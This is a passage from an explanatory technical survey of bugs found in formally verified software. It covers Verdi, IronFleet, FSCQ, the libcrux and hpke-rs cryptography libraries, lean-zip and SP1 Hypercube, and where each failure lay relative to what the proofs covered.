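The developers had assumed that a series of disk operations either happens completely or not at all. Fonseca and colleagues describe this as a mistaken belief and don't cite any place where it was written down. They recommend that developers formally specify the shim behavior that the verified code relies on. Such a specification would at least have given a tester something to check.

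A second recovery bug arose because the shim treated any failure to open the snapshot file as meaning that no snapshot existed yet. Opening a file can also fail for temporary reasons, such as too many files being open at once, so this bug could occur without a crash during the snapshot. In one test, the recovered servers answered clients as if they had no history from before the crash.

### Proved code that ran out of memory

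Three of Verdi's bugs appeared when a server had been offline and needed to catch up. If it had missed about 200 requests, the list of missing entries was too large for the receiver's buffer, and the receiver crashed. Verdi's developers enlarged the buffer. At about 2,500 missed requests, the list did not fit in a UDP packet, and the sender stopped responding to its clients. The developers improved the error handling, but the server still could not send a list that large.

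With both repairs in place, Fonseca and colleagues tested the system with a server more than 500,000 requests behind. This time the fault was in a function in the OCaml code generated from the verified Coq source. The function builds the list of missing entries by calling itself once per entry, and each call uses stack memory until it finishes. The memory ran out and the leading server crashed. A recovering server could crash each new leader in turn and so bring down the whole system.

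Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim bugs, as a fault in the runtime that the shim depends on. Of the bugs, it comes closest to being one in proved code. The function computes the right list, as its theorem states, but the theorem is about a mathematical function, which needs no memory. Verdi's proof does not cover memory use, much as CompCert's model assumes that memory never runs out.

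IronFleet had no shim bugs. Its proofs cover the conversion between messages and packet bytes, where several of the other systems had faults. Its developers also proved that every message fits into a UDP packet, which required them to limit the size of the service's state. IronFleet's server also kept nothing on disk, so it had no recovery code that could contain bugs.

### A specification that allows double counting

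IronFleet comes with a small example counter service. A client sends a request to increase the counter by one and waits for a reply. If the reply gets lost, the client can't tell whether the server received the request, so it sends it again. Most users of such a library expect exactly-once behaviour, where the server recognises the repeated request and does not count it again.

IronFleet's server filtered out duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server so that it no longer filtered out duplicates, and it still passed verification. They then combined the library's specification with the counter's and gave a machine-checked proof that a single request could leave the counter at any value. The original server would not do this, but if a later developer had accidentally broken the filter, the verifier would have accepted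 the result.

The developers confirmed that the specification lacked this guarantee but disagreed that this was a bug. They did not regard exactly-once behaviour as part of linearizability, and they pointed out that the service running on top of the library could filter duplicates itself. They said they had known about the omission, but they had not made it clear to readers of the specification. After the report, they added a comment to the source code. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, course notes on the 2017 paper, calls the omission an ambiguity in the specification.

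For someone who uses the library, the missing guarantee matters more than the argument over the word "linearizable". Two groups of specialists read the word differently, and Fonseca and colleagues say that they did not notice at first that the guarantee was missing.

The other specification bug was in one of Chapar's example client programs. One user uploads a photo and then posts a message announcing it. A second user who reads the message should be able to see the photo. If the message read "Uploaded", the program asserted that the message was not empty, which could never fail. It should have asserted that the photo was not empty. Chapar's developers accepted the correction.

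### A dead prover that counted as success

IronFleet's proofs go through a chain of programs. A build tool called NuBuild runs the verifier Dafny on each source file, Dafny passes the work to a program called Boogie, and Boogie asks the solver Z3 whether the required conditions hold. Fonseca and colleagues found that this chain could approve any program at all, including one that asserted "false":

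1. The IronFleet package contained a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed as soon as it started.
2. Dafny printed a summary with the number of errors, followed by a second message that the prover had died. The summary counted only errors that Z3 had found, and a crashed Z3 had found none.
3. NuBuild searched this output for the summary first. It found the summary, read zero errors and stopped looking, so it never reached the second message.
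4. NuBuild compiled the program and gave no warning.

The proof's unwritten assumption here was that zero reported errors meant the prover had run and finished. This assumption followed from the order in which NuBuild looked for two pieces of text. The developers fixed the package and accepted a patch from Fonseca and colleagues that changed the order.

Fonseca and colleagues noticed the failure because the mismatched libraries made it happen every time. In ordinary use it could have been rare and much harder to notice. An operating system short of memory may shut down Z3 while it is checking a single file, and NuBuild could spread its work over a cluster of machines, any one of which might have this problem. The build also took about as long as usual, so its duration would not have revealed the failure.

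A related bug appeared when the user interrupted verification from the keyboard on Linux or macOS. Dafny reported that there were no errors, because Boogie handled one kind of failure in the prover but not the kind that an interruption causes. Boogie's developers fixed this too.

Of the five kinds of failure, these are faults in the build and proof tools, because there was no proof for a checker to wrongly accept. NuBuild treated a run as successful if no errors were reported. In Isabelle/HOL, a search program that crashes produces no theorem, so later steps have nothing to build on. A script that runs Isabelle could still misreport the outcome, but the default is safer. Fonseca and colleagues similarly recommend verifiers that report an error whenever something unexpected happens.

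### Testing what the proof assumes

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests called PK, short for Panacea Kit, based on the bugs they had found. It checks what the verified code relies on, not the verified code itself.

To test the shim, the researchers linked three small programs directly to Verdi's unverified code, leaving out the verified part. These programs check that messages arrive intact between servers and between clients and servers, and that the log is complete after recovery. As they run, the fuzzer duplicates and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns false error codes. Testing only the shim leaves much less behaviour to explore than testing a whole server.

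To test the specification, PK changes the implementation, for example by deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still passes, the specification does not require what the deleted statement did. PK makes these changes at random, and finding a gap often requires matching changes in several places at once. On three IronFleet functions, PK needed on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to disable duplicate filtering in a way that still verified. A developer also has to tell PK which functions to try.

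The toolchain tests are the simplest. They feed the verifier programs that ought to fail, under various conditions, and check that it rejects them.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the exhausted stack, the useless assertion in Chapar's client and the keyboard interruption. That figure is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs it would find in another system, since Fonseca and colleagues already knew about these 16 when they designed it. The methods are easier to apply to other systems, and running a few false programs through a verifier takes almost no effort.

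The developers confirmed all the problems that Fonseca and colleagues reported, except for the disputed bug in IronFleet's specification. When the study appeared, the developers had fixed six of the 16 problems, including two that Verdi's developers had found independently, but most of the shim bugs were still open.

### FSCQ and the lost four kilobytes

A file system organises data on a disk into files. For speed, it keeps recent changes in memory and writes them to disk later, so a power cut can destroy them. A program that must not lose a change calls `fsync` or `fdatasync`, which should return only once the file's data are safely stored. FSCQ, which researchers at MIT presented in 2015, is a file system with a machine-checked proof that it recovers correctly from a crash at any point.

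Its developers first had to decide what "correctly" meant. POSIX, the standard for such calls, is so vague that a system may legally return from `fsync` without making the data durable. The developers therefore wrote their own specification and proved the file system against it in Coq, which generates Haskell code. The slides for *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* list Coq's extractor and the Haskell compiler and runtime in the trusted computing base. A good deal of code also lies between FSCQ and the programs that use it. Zeldovich's *Certifying a Crash-safe File System* shows a request going from the program to the Linux kernel and then through FUSE, an interface that lets an ordinary program act as a file system.

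Mohan, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing*, tested file systems without looking at their code. They noticed that most known crash bugs in Linux need three or fewer operations on a new, nearly empty disk, followed by a crash just after a call such as `fsync`. This makes it practical to try every short sequence. Their tool ACE generates the sequences. A second tool, CrashMonkey, records what the file system writes, rebuilds the disk as it would be if the power had failed just after such a call, lets the file system recover, and checks that everything the program had asked to save is there.

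In two days on 65 machines, they found ten new bugs in btrfs and F2FS, two widely used Linux file systems. They ran only the 300 shortest sequences on FSCQ, and one of these lost data:

1. Write the first 4 kilobytes of a file.
2. Save everything to disk.
3. Write the next 4 kilobytes.
4. Call `fdatasync` on the file.
5. Crash.

After recovery the file should have been 8 kilobytes long, but it was 4. Mohan and colleagues traced the fault to an optimisation in the unverified code that connects FSCQ's Haskell program to C. FSCQ's developers acknowledged the bug and released a fix titled "Disable Logged Writes for Crash Safety". The theorem covers only the verified code, so it was not at fault, but people running FSCQ would have taken it to rule out this failure.

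MIT's course notes state that FSCQ's specification of `fdatasync` did not match what some users expected, but they do not link this to a particular bug. If the remark refers to the same incident, the specification may also have contributed. *CrashMonkey and ACE* (Mohan and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the crash-testing study, acknowledges that verified file systems can have bugs in either the specification or unverified components, but it again attributes FSCQ's bug to unverified components.

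FSCQ's specification left open which error codes to return, and its unverified Haskell code at one point called the wrong verified function. Proving each function correct can't prevent such a call, because the function called and the one intended both meet their specifications.

The same 300 sequences found no bugs in Yxv6, another verified file system, though a test that short is weak evidence that it has none. A year later, Kim, Xu and colleagues used randomly generated inputs instead of a complete list of short ones in *Finding Semantic Bugs in File Systems with an Extensible Fuzzing Framework* (2019). They reported 91 new bugs in Linux file systems, including one in FSCQ.

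## Verified cryptographic libraries: libcrux and HACL*

A cryptographic library contains the functions that other programs call to encrypt data, sign it or agree on a secret key. These functions are easier to verify than servers or file systems because they are short, do little besides arithmetic, and published standards define their results exactly. But most programs call them through a layer of ordinary code that picks the right version for the processor, counts messages and passes on errors, and that layer is often unverified.

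### What the proofs cover

Researchers try to prove up to three things about a cryptographic function:

- Memory safety: it never reads or writes outside the memory it may use. In Rust, a language whose compiler already prevents most such errors, they prove instead that the function never panics, which means stopping the program because of an error.
- Functional correctness: for every input, it returns the value that a mathematical specification prescribes.
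- Secret independence: it never branches on a secret or uses one to choose a memory address, since either could reveal the secret through timing.

HACL* is a library that Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A compiler called KaRaMeL turns the verified code into C, which Firefox and Linux use. The company Cryspen later built libcrux, a library in Rust. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes two sources of libcrux's code. For older algorithms, a research tool translates HACL* into Rust, and developers add interfaces by hand without proofs. For newer algorithms, developers write Rust directly, and a tool called hax translates it into F* so they can prove properties of it. The newer algorithms include ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, which cryptographers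 designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

Anyone who installs libcrux gets proved and unproved modules in one package. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the build file for ML-DSA listed 27 modules for verification, covering arithmetic, encoding and type definitions. F* admitted all the others, meaning it accepted statements about them without proof. These included the top-level code for the three operations users need from ML-DSA, which are generating keys, signing and checking signatures.

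The effort of verification explains much of this. Bhargavan wrote in his slides for the OpenSSL Conference that each verified component of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, took many PhD student-years. About 90% of the time went into proving memory safety for C and assembly, which is a good reason to switch to Rust.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities and two interested parties

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a library from the same company for encrypting messages to a public key. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi uses the title phrase for the gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has actually verified.

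Kobeissi calls the company Cryspen in some copies of the paper and CE Labs in others. Cryspen launched CE Labs as a spin-off on 25 June 2026 (*Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), the date of the paper's latest revision. The company involved in the February dispute was Cryspen.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which sells security audits. In May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs, and advertised it with benchmarks comparing the two. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who wrote the maintainers' reply, helps maintain both libcrux and HACL* and co-founded Cryspen, which sells support for libcrux.

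They also quarrelled over how Kobeissi reported the flaws. Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) complains that Cryspen closed the critics' four proposed fixes, blocked their account and then applied the fixes without credit. In his reply, Bhargavan does not discuss this but asks reviewers to be constructive and patient. The technical findings don't depend on this dispute, because the source code is public and Cryspen has fixed several of the flaws.

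### A processor instruction that some machines lack

SHA-3 is a hash function, which turns any input into a short digest that looks random. It repeatedly XORs two 64-bit words (each bit of the result is 1 where the inputs differ) and rotates the result, so that bits pushed off one end return at the other. Some Arm processors can do both steps in one instruction. For those that can't, libcrux had an unverified fallback made of ordinary instructions.

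The fallback was meant to rotate a XOR b by shifting one copy left and another right, then joining the two. According to the vulnerability database Miggo, it shifted b left instead of a XOR b. For example, if a is the four-bit word 1100 and b is 1010, then a XOR b is 0110, and rotating it left by one place gives 1100. Shifting b left instead gives 0100, and the right-shifted copy of 0110 contributes only zeros, so the result is 0100.

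ML-KEM and ML-DSA use SHA-3 to expand a short random seed into the numbers that make up a key. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025 that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same seed on an Ampere server running Linux and on an Apple computer. GitLab Advisory Database's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) lists wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures among the consequences. If two people's machines compute different SHA-3 outputs from the same input, they can fail to agree on a key and be unable to read each other's messages.

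The proofs assumed that the function representing this instruction behaved the same on every machine. Bhargavan writes that he introduced the bug himself and that the modern Arm machines he tested on never ran the fallback. Forcing the fallback to run and comparing its digests with published ones would have exposed the error.

Users of the messaging app Signal did have decryption failures, but Kobeissi attributes them to a different bug. They occurred in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, which keeps replacing a conversation's keys by a method meant to resist quantum computers. The failures happened because libcrux's backends, the versions of an algorithm written for different processors, handled byte order differently. That code was also unverified, and the bug broke a similar assumption, that all backends compute the same function.

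### A repeated nonce and an unchecked zero

hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard for sending a series of encrypted messages to the owner of a public key. Each message needs its own nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. HPKE derives it from a counter. The standard allows the counter to go up to 2⁹⁶ − 1, but hpke-rs stored it in 32 bits, which hold values only up to 4,294,967,295. The code did check for overflow, but by comparing the counter with a limit that a 32-bit number can never reach.

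If the nonce counter overflows, a Rust program built with the usual settings for testing stops, but one built with the usual settings for release silently resets the counter to zero. The next message then gets the same nonce as the first.

The cipher ChaCha20-Poly1305 encrypts a message m by XORing it with a stream of bits k that depends only on the key and the nonce. If two messages share k, an eavesdropper can combine their ciphertexts:

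(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The stream cancels out, so anyone who knows or guesses one message can read the other. With the cipher AES-GCM, a repeated nonce also reveals the authentication key, which lets an attacker forge messages.

Symbolic Software calls this flaw critical and objects that Cryspen's advisory rated it medium. The damage would be severe, but only after a sender encrypts about 4.3 billion messages in one HPKE session, which takes about 50 days at a thousand messages a second. Cryspen's rating is defensible because most applications will never send that many messages in one session.

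The failed assumption was that the caller never repeats a nonce. A proof of a cipher's functional correctness still holds without this assumption, because the cipher returns the right output for any nonce it receives. But the secrecy of the messages depends on nonces not being repeated, and hpke-rs was responsible for ensuring that.

Formal verification could have caught this bug, although Symbolic Software describes such flaws as the kind it is not designed to catch. *The Verification Facade* (2026), Symbolic Software's later criticism of hax, confirms that hax requires a proof that each ordinary addition can't overflow. Nobody had put the counter through hax, but a developer who did would have been unable to complete that proof.

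Another flaw in hpke-rs could be exploited without a long wait. Two parties use the function X25519 to compute a shared secret, each combining its own private key with the other's public key. For a few special public keys, X25519 correctly returns zero whatever the other party's private key is. The HPKE standard requires the program to check for a zero result and abort, but hpke-rs did not. An attacker who could supply such a public key could therefore predict the shared secret and the keys derived from it. The fix was a single comparison. The missing check was supposed to guarantee that the secret was not zero, which the rest of the protocol assumes.

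An AES-GCM wrapper in another libcrux package, libcrux-psq, had a simpler fault. The verified function correctly reported an error when a message failed authentication, but the wrapper panicked on any error, so one malformed message could crash the program. The correct error handling was commented out on the next line.

### Four flaws in specifications and proofs

On 12 February 2026, Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software answered with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which describes three flaws in ML-KEM's specification and proofs. A week later, Symbolic Software reported another in ML-DSA's.

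| Where | Faulty statement | Correct statement |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM, decompressing numbers | add 1,664 before dividing | add half the divisor |
| ML-KEM, encryption | add polynomials in two different representations | convert to one representation first |
| ML-KEM, reading 12-bit numbers | each number fits in 1 bit | each number fits in 12 bits |
| ML-DSA, multiplication on Intel processors | the product of x and y is x × x | the product is x × y |

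The decompression error is the easiest to follow. ML-KEM saves space by rounding numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits. To get an approximate value back from the compressed number x, a program computes 3,329 × x / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number, usually by adding half the divisor to the numerator, dividing, and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1,664, the right amount for the compression formula, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1, it therefore decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0, and 1 to (3,329 + 1,664) / 2 = 2,496 instead of the (3,329 + 1) / 2 = 1,665 that the standard requires.

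Symbolic Software found no error in the compiled program in any of the four cases. The Rust code for decompression, for example, rounds correctly. An attempt to prove that this code meets the faulty specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. Nobody had completed that proof, because the build system admitted the module that should have contained it, meaning that it accepted the module without proof.

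The false statement about 12-bit numbers survived for a related reason. F* takes a long time to check some modules, so the build system accepts them without fully checking their proofs unless a developer changes a setting. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated script that changed it. The project's status file still recorded a "yes" for the module's correctness, while a comment at the top of the source file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* had not fully checked the proofs. Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification again before the developers accept it. If Symbolic Software's account of the build is accurate, this was not true of the slow modules. As with IronFleet's crashed solver, the build reported success without a proof, but in libcrux the cause was a deliberate setting.

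The multiplication error is different, because running more proofs would not have caught it. F* cannot check what a processor instruction does, so the developers described its behavior in axioms. They also wrote a definition of multiplication, mistakenly typing x twice, and hid it from the solver. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof for this part of ML-DSA rests on false axioms. That is formally correct but probably overstates the practical effect. The solver used only the axioms, which describe ordinary multiplication and become true once the wrong letter is corrected. Testing the definition against a real processor, as Monniaux and Boulmé recommend for CompCert, would have revealed the mistake with almost any pair of numbers.

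These flaws show that some of what Cryspen presented as verified was wrong, but none is a case in which F* checked a complete proof and the compiled code was still wrong. Testing also supports the running code for ML-KEM. In differential tests of post-quantum implementations, bshastry ran about 10 million executions that included libcrux's ML-KEM and found no disagreement. However, Signal uses a C version of this code that other tools translate from the Rust, and the proofs do not cover the translation.

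RustSec (2026), a database of flaws in Rust packages, reports a later bug in ML-DSA's code for Intel processors, which mishandled a rare case when checking signatures. Someone who had generated a malicious key could get the code to accept an invalid signature. Bhargavan's claim would no longer hold even for running code if the faulty function belonged to a module with a fully checked proof, but the advisory doesn't establish whether it did.

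### The maintainers' reply and HACL*'s record

Bhargavan accepts that verified libraries contain bugs. In his experience, the bugs appear in unverified parts, such as platform-specific code and interfaces, while large verified parts stay free of them. His main evidence is HACL*. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F*, and their tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from it. The generated code also needs 1,800 lines of C stubs, which are small trusted functions that come with the KaRaMeL compiler.

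HACL* had several bugs between 2017 and 2026. Twice, the developers found errors in the specifications. More often, users found errors in the stubs, such as mishandled byte order on platforms that the project's automated tests did not cover. The stubs are only about 1.3% as large as the generated code, so the errors were concentrated in a small part of the library. Bhargavan doesn't give the number of stub bugs needed to calculate a rate.

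The two specification errors matter more than his summary suggests. He says the developers had to change "the code and proofs" to correct them. So HACL* contained code that needed correcting despite a valid proof, because the specification it met was wrong. The claim that verified code has stayed free of bugs is true only if a bug means a departure from the specification, which is also how seL4's developers count bugs.

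Bhargavan says users still have to trust F*, KaRaMeL, the C or Rust compiler, hax, system libraries and all the unverified code. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, argues that hax deserves particular scrutiny because the F* model it produces can differ from the Rust program. Bhargavan also warns that a compiler can introduce secret-dependent branches into code that had none. Cryspen therefore offers no formal guarantee that the compiled libcrux resists timing attacks, and Bhargavan asks anyone worried about them to contact the company first.

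Symbolic Software's best criticism of Bhargavan's reply is that it omits flaws in hpke-rs that critics had already published, including the repeated nonce and the unchecked zero. The reply discusses only the SHA-3 fallback and an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. Both sides agree that most of the bugs were in code the proofs didn't cover. They disagree mainly about whether users could tell which code that was.

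### How users learn where the boundary is

The 2023 package description, preserved in Rust Digger's *libcrux*, begins by calling libcrux "a formally verified cryptographic library". *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (Bernstein, 2026) quotes a stronger claim by Cryspen in a footnote, that its implementations "are verified to be panic free, functionally correct, and secret independent". Neither sentence restricts the claim to certain modules.

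The libcrux code that checks ML-DSA signatures had no proof, though a reader could easily conclude that it did. Two of the nine flaws Kobeissi reported were in that code. A valid signature contains numbers that must stay below a limit, which is 130,994 in the smallest version of the scheme. The code compared them with 262,066 instead. The signature's encoding cannot represent anything above 131,072, so no signature could fail this test. The other flaw was a missing check on the last entry in a list of counts. Cryspen fixed both on 4 March 2026.

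Bernstein, a cryptographer who works for neither company, does not consider either flaw severe, because neither is known to let an attacker quickly forge a signature on a new message. He also notes that Firefox and OpenSSH used libcrux but had not adopted ML-DSA when he last checked. Users were therefore in less danger than the headlines implied, for reasons that did not involve a proof.

Cryspen began to revise its documentation in the week of Bhargavan's reply. In April 2026, the company claimed on its product page, *libcrux*, that verification removes certain bugs from "large sections of its codebase", and called the library a pre-release. It also described the post-quantum algorithms there as verified for runtime safety and functional correctness, without limiting this to certain modules. In the description in *libcrux 0.0.4*, Cryspen writes that the library "uses" verified code from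 HACL* and "includes" Rust code verified with hax. The tagline above the description is still "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library".

The qualified phrases are more accurate than the 2023 wording, but they don't help a developer decide whether to rely on a particular function. "Large sections" may or may not include the signature check. To find out in early 2026, the developer would have had to consult the status file, the source code comments and the build settings, which contradicted each other for at least one module. Only the build settings determined what F* checked.

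Kobeissi compares libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. He finds the same types of failure in both, but the projects differ greatly in how they document the boundary, whether their automated builds run the proofs and how clearly they state what the proofs cover. All three take less work to improve than the proofs do.

seL4's single published list of assumptions avoids much of the confusion. A cryptographic library would need something longer, because it contains many algorithms, often with several backends each, and different modules have proofs of different properties. A useful version would be a table with a row for each function that users can call and each type of processor. It would name the properties proved and any code the function reaches without a checked proof. The build system should generate the table from the proofs it has just run, so that nobody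 can enter a "yes" by hand. For ML-DSA in early 2026, the row for checking a signature would have listed the top-level code as unproved.

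## Programs proved with AI help or in Lean: lean-zip and SP1 Hypercube

Proving seL4 correct took about 20 person-years. In 2026, AI agents write many proofs of this kind in days, and other agents look for bugs in the results. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, proved 258 of the 260 lemmas of an existing Rocq proof with no human help beyond the prompt. The blog ImperialViolet (2026) argues that language models could also do much of the work of repairing proofs after code changes, which has long slowed seL4's developers. Slides from the Lean project (2026) quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

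Bug hunting has sped up too. The security company Trail of Bits works with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in more than 30 open-source projects. One of its reports is titled *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026).

Both cases below use Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. Lean's proof checker is called the kernel (no relation to an operating-system kernel). A compiler turns Lean programs into C so that they can run, and a runtime partly written in C++ handles memory and files. The kernel does not check the compiler or the runtime.

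### What lean-zip's main theorem covers

zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, announced that Claude had converted it to Lean and proved key properties of the result with minimal human guidance. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, and his colleague Kim Morrison ran the experiment. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, called lean-zip, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then stated and proved theorems about this version. A faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one, was still in progress.

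The main theorem concerns a round trip. For every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level l,

decompress(compress(d, l)) = d

The size limit comes from the proof, not the file format. A common way to prove in Lean that a function always finishes is to give it a counter, called fuel, that falls at every step and stops the function at zero. The proof then has to show that the fuel never runs out too early. According to de Moura, Claude picked a limit good enough to complete the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it.

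A pair of functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. More seriously, the theorem applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed. Most files that people decompress come from other programs, and a few come from attackers. Given a damaged or malicious file, the decompressor could report an error, return nonsense or use up all the memory, and the theorem would still be true. De Moura also mentions theorems for two related formats, raw DEFLATE and gzip, but those are also round-trip theorems. For files made by other software, he offers the test suite as evidence.

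### 105 million executions

Over a weekend in April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, and he described the outcome in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). Before starting, he removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up early if it knew the code had proofs. He also removed the optional links to the original C library so that the agent could test only code written in Lean.

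The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which fed lean-zip altered inputs and checked for crashes. It used them with tools such as AddressSanitizer and Valgrind, which detect invalid memory access. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 executions, it had found four inputs that crashed the program, which revealed two bugs.

One was in the code that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the number first. No theorem covered lean-zip's archive code, even in the original version, so Gopinathan was not quite right to say that only verified code was left after his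 changes.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes, where the extra 24 hold a header. It computes this sum in 64 bits, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, but the program can read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Another 156-byte ZIP file triggered this bug.

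The overflow affected every version of Lean at the time, so it could affect any Lean program that lets an outsider choose how many bytes to read. Gopinathan reported it and later added that a fix was pending. In lean-zip, the missing size check exposed both bugs. Nobody had stated a theorem that the archive code never requests more compressed data than the file contains. Such a theorem would have ruled out the first bug and prevented this way of triggering the overflow.

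The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Gopinathan considers this the remarkable result, and it is impressive for a kind of program with a long history of such errors. But it is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks, because Lean prevents most memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem. The archive code, which had no theorems, had no memory errors either. The main theorem rules out a different kind of error, in which the decompressor silently returns the wrong data, and AddressSanitizer and Valgrind do not detect that.

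### Whether this was a bug in a verified program

People who discussed Gopinathan's post disagreed about its title. Some argued that lean-zip was a verified tool with bugs, since users run the whole tool, not just the functions in the theorem. Lean's promoters had encouraged this reading. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), slides for a talk that March, sums up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

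In lean-zip's defence, nothing Lean proved turned out to be false. One bug was in the archive code, which had no theorem, and the other was in the runtime, which belongs to Lean rather than to lean-zip. Gopinathan reaches a similar conclusion. He places both bugs outside what the proofs cover and compares them with the bugs found with Csmith in CompCert's unverified front end.

The crash on large sizes was plainly a bug in lean-zip. The overflow was not, although lean-zip's users were exposed to it. The phrase "every possible input" in De Moura's slogan causes the confusion. It is accurate for data under a gigabyte that is compressed and then decompressed, but readers will naturally take it to mean every file the tool might open.

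De Moura also writes that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the whole is correct "by construction". lean-zip does not refute this, because the archive code had no proof, but it shows how demanding the condition is. The specification would have to cover what the archive code may request from the runtime, and the runtime would need a proof that it provides this.

### What Succinct announced about SP1 Hypercube

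SP1 Hypercube, made by the company Succinct, runs a program compiled for RISC-V processors and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Others can check the proof without rerunning the program. Its uses include checking blocks of transactions on Ethereum, so an error could be expensive. Each cryptographic proof is about one run of one program, while separate Lean proofs are about SP1 itself and are supposed to show that it can't certify a false run.

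SP1 records each executed instruction as a row of numbers that must satisfy a set of equations, called constraints. A row for the ADD instruction has 34 numbers. The Lean theorem for ADD is that if a row satisfies the constraints and its starting values match the state of the machine, then the row leads to the same new state as ADD does in the official RISC-V model, written in the Sail language.

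In October 2025, Succinct announced in *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified "the correctness of all of the core RV-64 chips". A chip is a set of constraints for one or more related instructions, and the claim covered 62 instructions. Succinct listed several things it had not proved, such as the mechanism that connects statements about different chips and the consistency of memory between steps. Later claims were shorter, such as the promise of "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints" in Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*.

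Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, an analysis on the Ethereum Foundation's site, objects to the word "correctness". A correct set of constraints should have two properties:

- Soundness: if a row satisfies the constraints, it describes a correct step.
- Completeness: if a step is correct, some row describing it satisfies the constraints.

The Lean project set out to prove only soundness, which prevents a cheat from certifying a false result. It did not aim to prove completeness, which ensures that an honest user can certify a true one. Constraints that no row could satisfy would still be sound, just as a compiler that rejects every program satisfies CompCert's theorem.

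### A jump that SP1 could not prove

The bug Gunton describes was a failure of completeness. The RISC-V instruction JALR adds a constant to a register, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 did not set the lowest bit to zero, and it required the sum to be divisible by 4 because instructions start at multiples of 4.

Suppose a jump instruction adds the constant 1 to a register that holds 4,096. A RISC-V processor clears the lowest bit of the sum, 4,097, and jumps to 4,096. SP1 kept 4,097, which is not divisible by 4. In tests, its prover, the part that produces the cryptographic proof, crashed, and the constraints would have ruled out a valid proof even without the crash. Compilers almost never produce such a jump, but someone who could get one into a program might use it to stop the prover.

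The official RISC-V tests exposed the error. SP1 version 6.0.2 passed 62 of the 64 tests in the relevant set. It failed the tests for JALR and FENCE, an instruction that SP1 has never supported. Succinct corrected JALR in version 6.1.0.

The JALR theorem had an extra condition, that the sum before any clearing of bits is divisible by 4. This excludes exactly the inputs on which SP1 failed. According to a comment next to the condition, a newer version of SP1 would make it possible to prove the condition instead of assuming it. Proving it would not have revealed the bug, because the constraints reject any sum that is not divisible by 4. Every row that satisfies them therefore meets the condition, and clearing the lowest bit changes nothing for those rows. SP1 would still have failed on a valid program, and only a proof of completeness or a test could have caught this.

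### Empty and mistaken theorems

After the JALR discovery, Alex Hicks used an AI agent to audit the other theorems. He gave it JALR as an example and asked it to list each theorem with its assumptions and judge both against the RISC-V specification. Combining its findings with the proofs that were visibly unfinished or missing, Gunton counts complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions:

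| Group | Announced | Complete and correct | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | SLTI's theorem proved nothing |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | JALR's theorem excluded valid inputs; LUI and AUIPC had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | six load instructions had unfinished proofs, four of them against the wrong specification; LD had no theorem |

SLTI checks whether a register is smaller than a constant. Because of a copying mistake, its theorem assumed that one number in the row was both 0 and 1. No row can meet that condition, so the theorem was true for any constraints, and Lean accepted it. The corrected theorem was easy to prove, so SP1 had handled SLTI properly all along.

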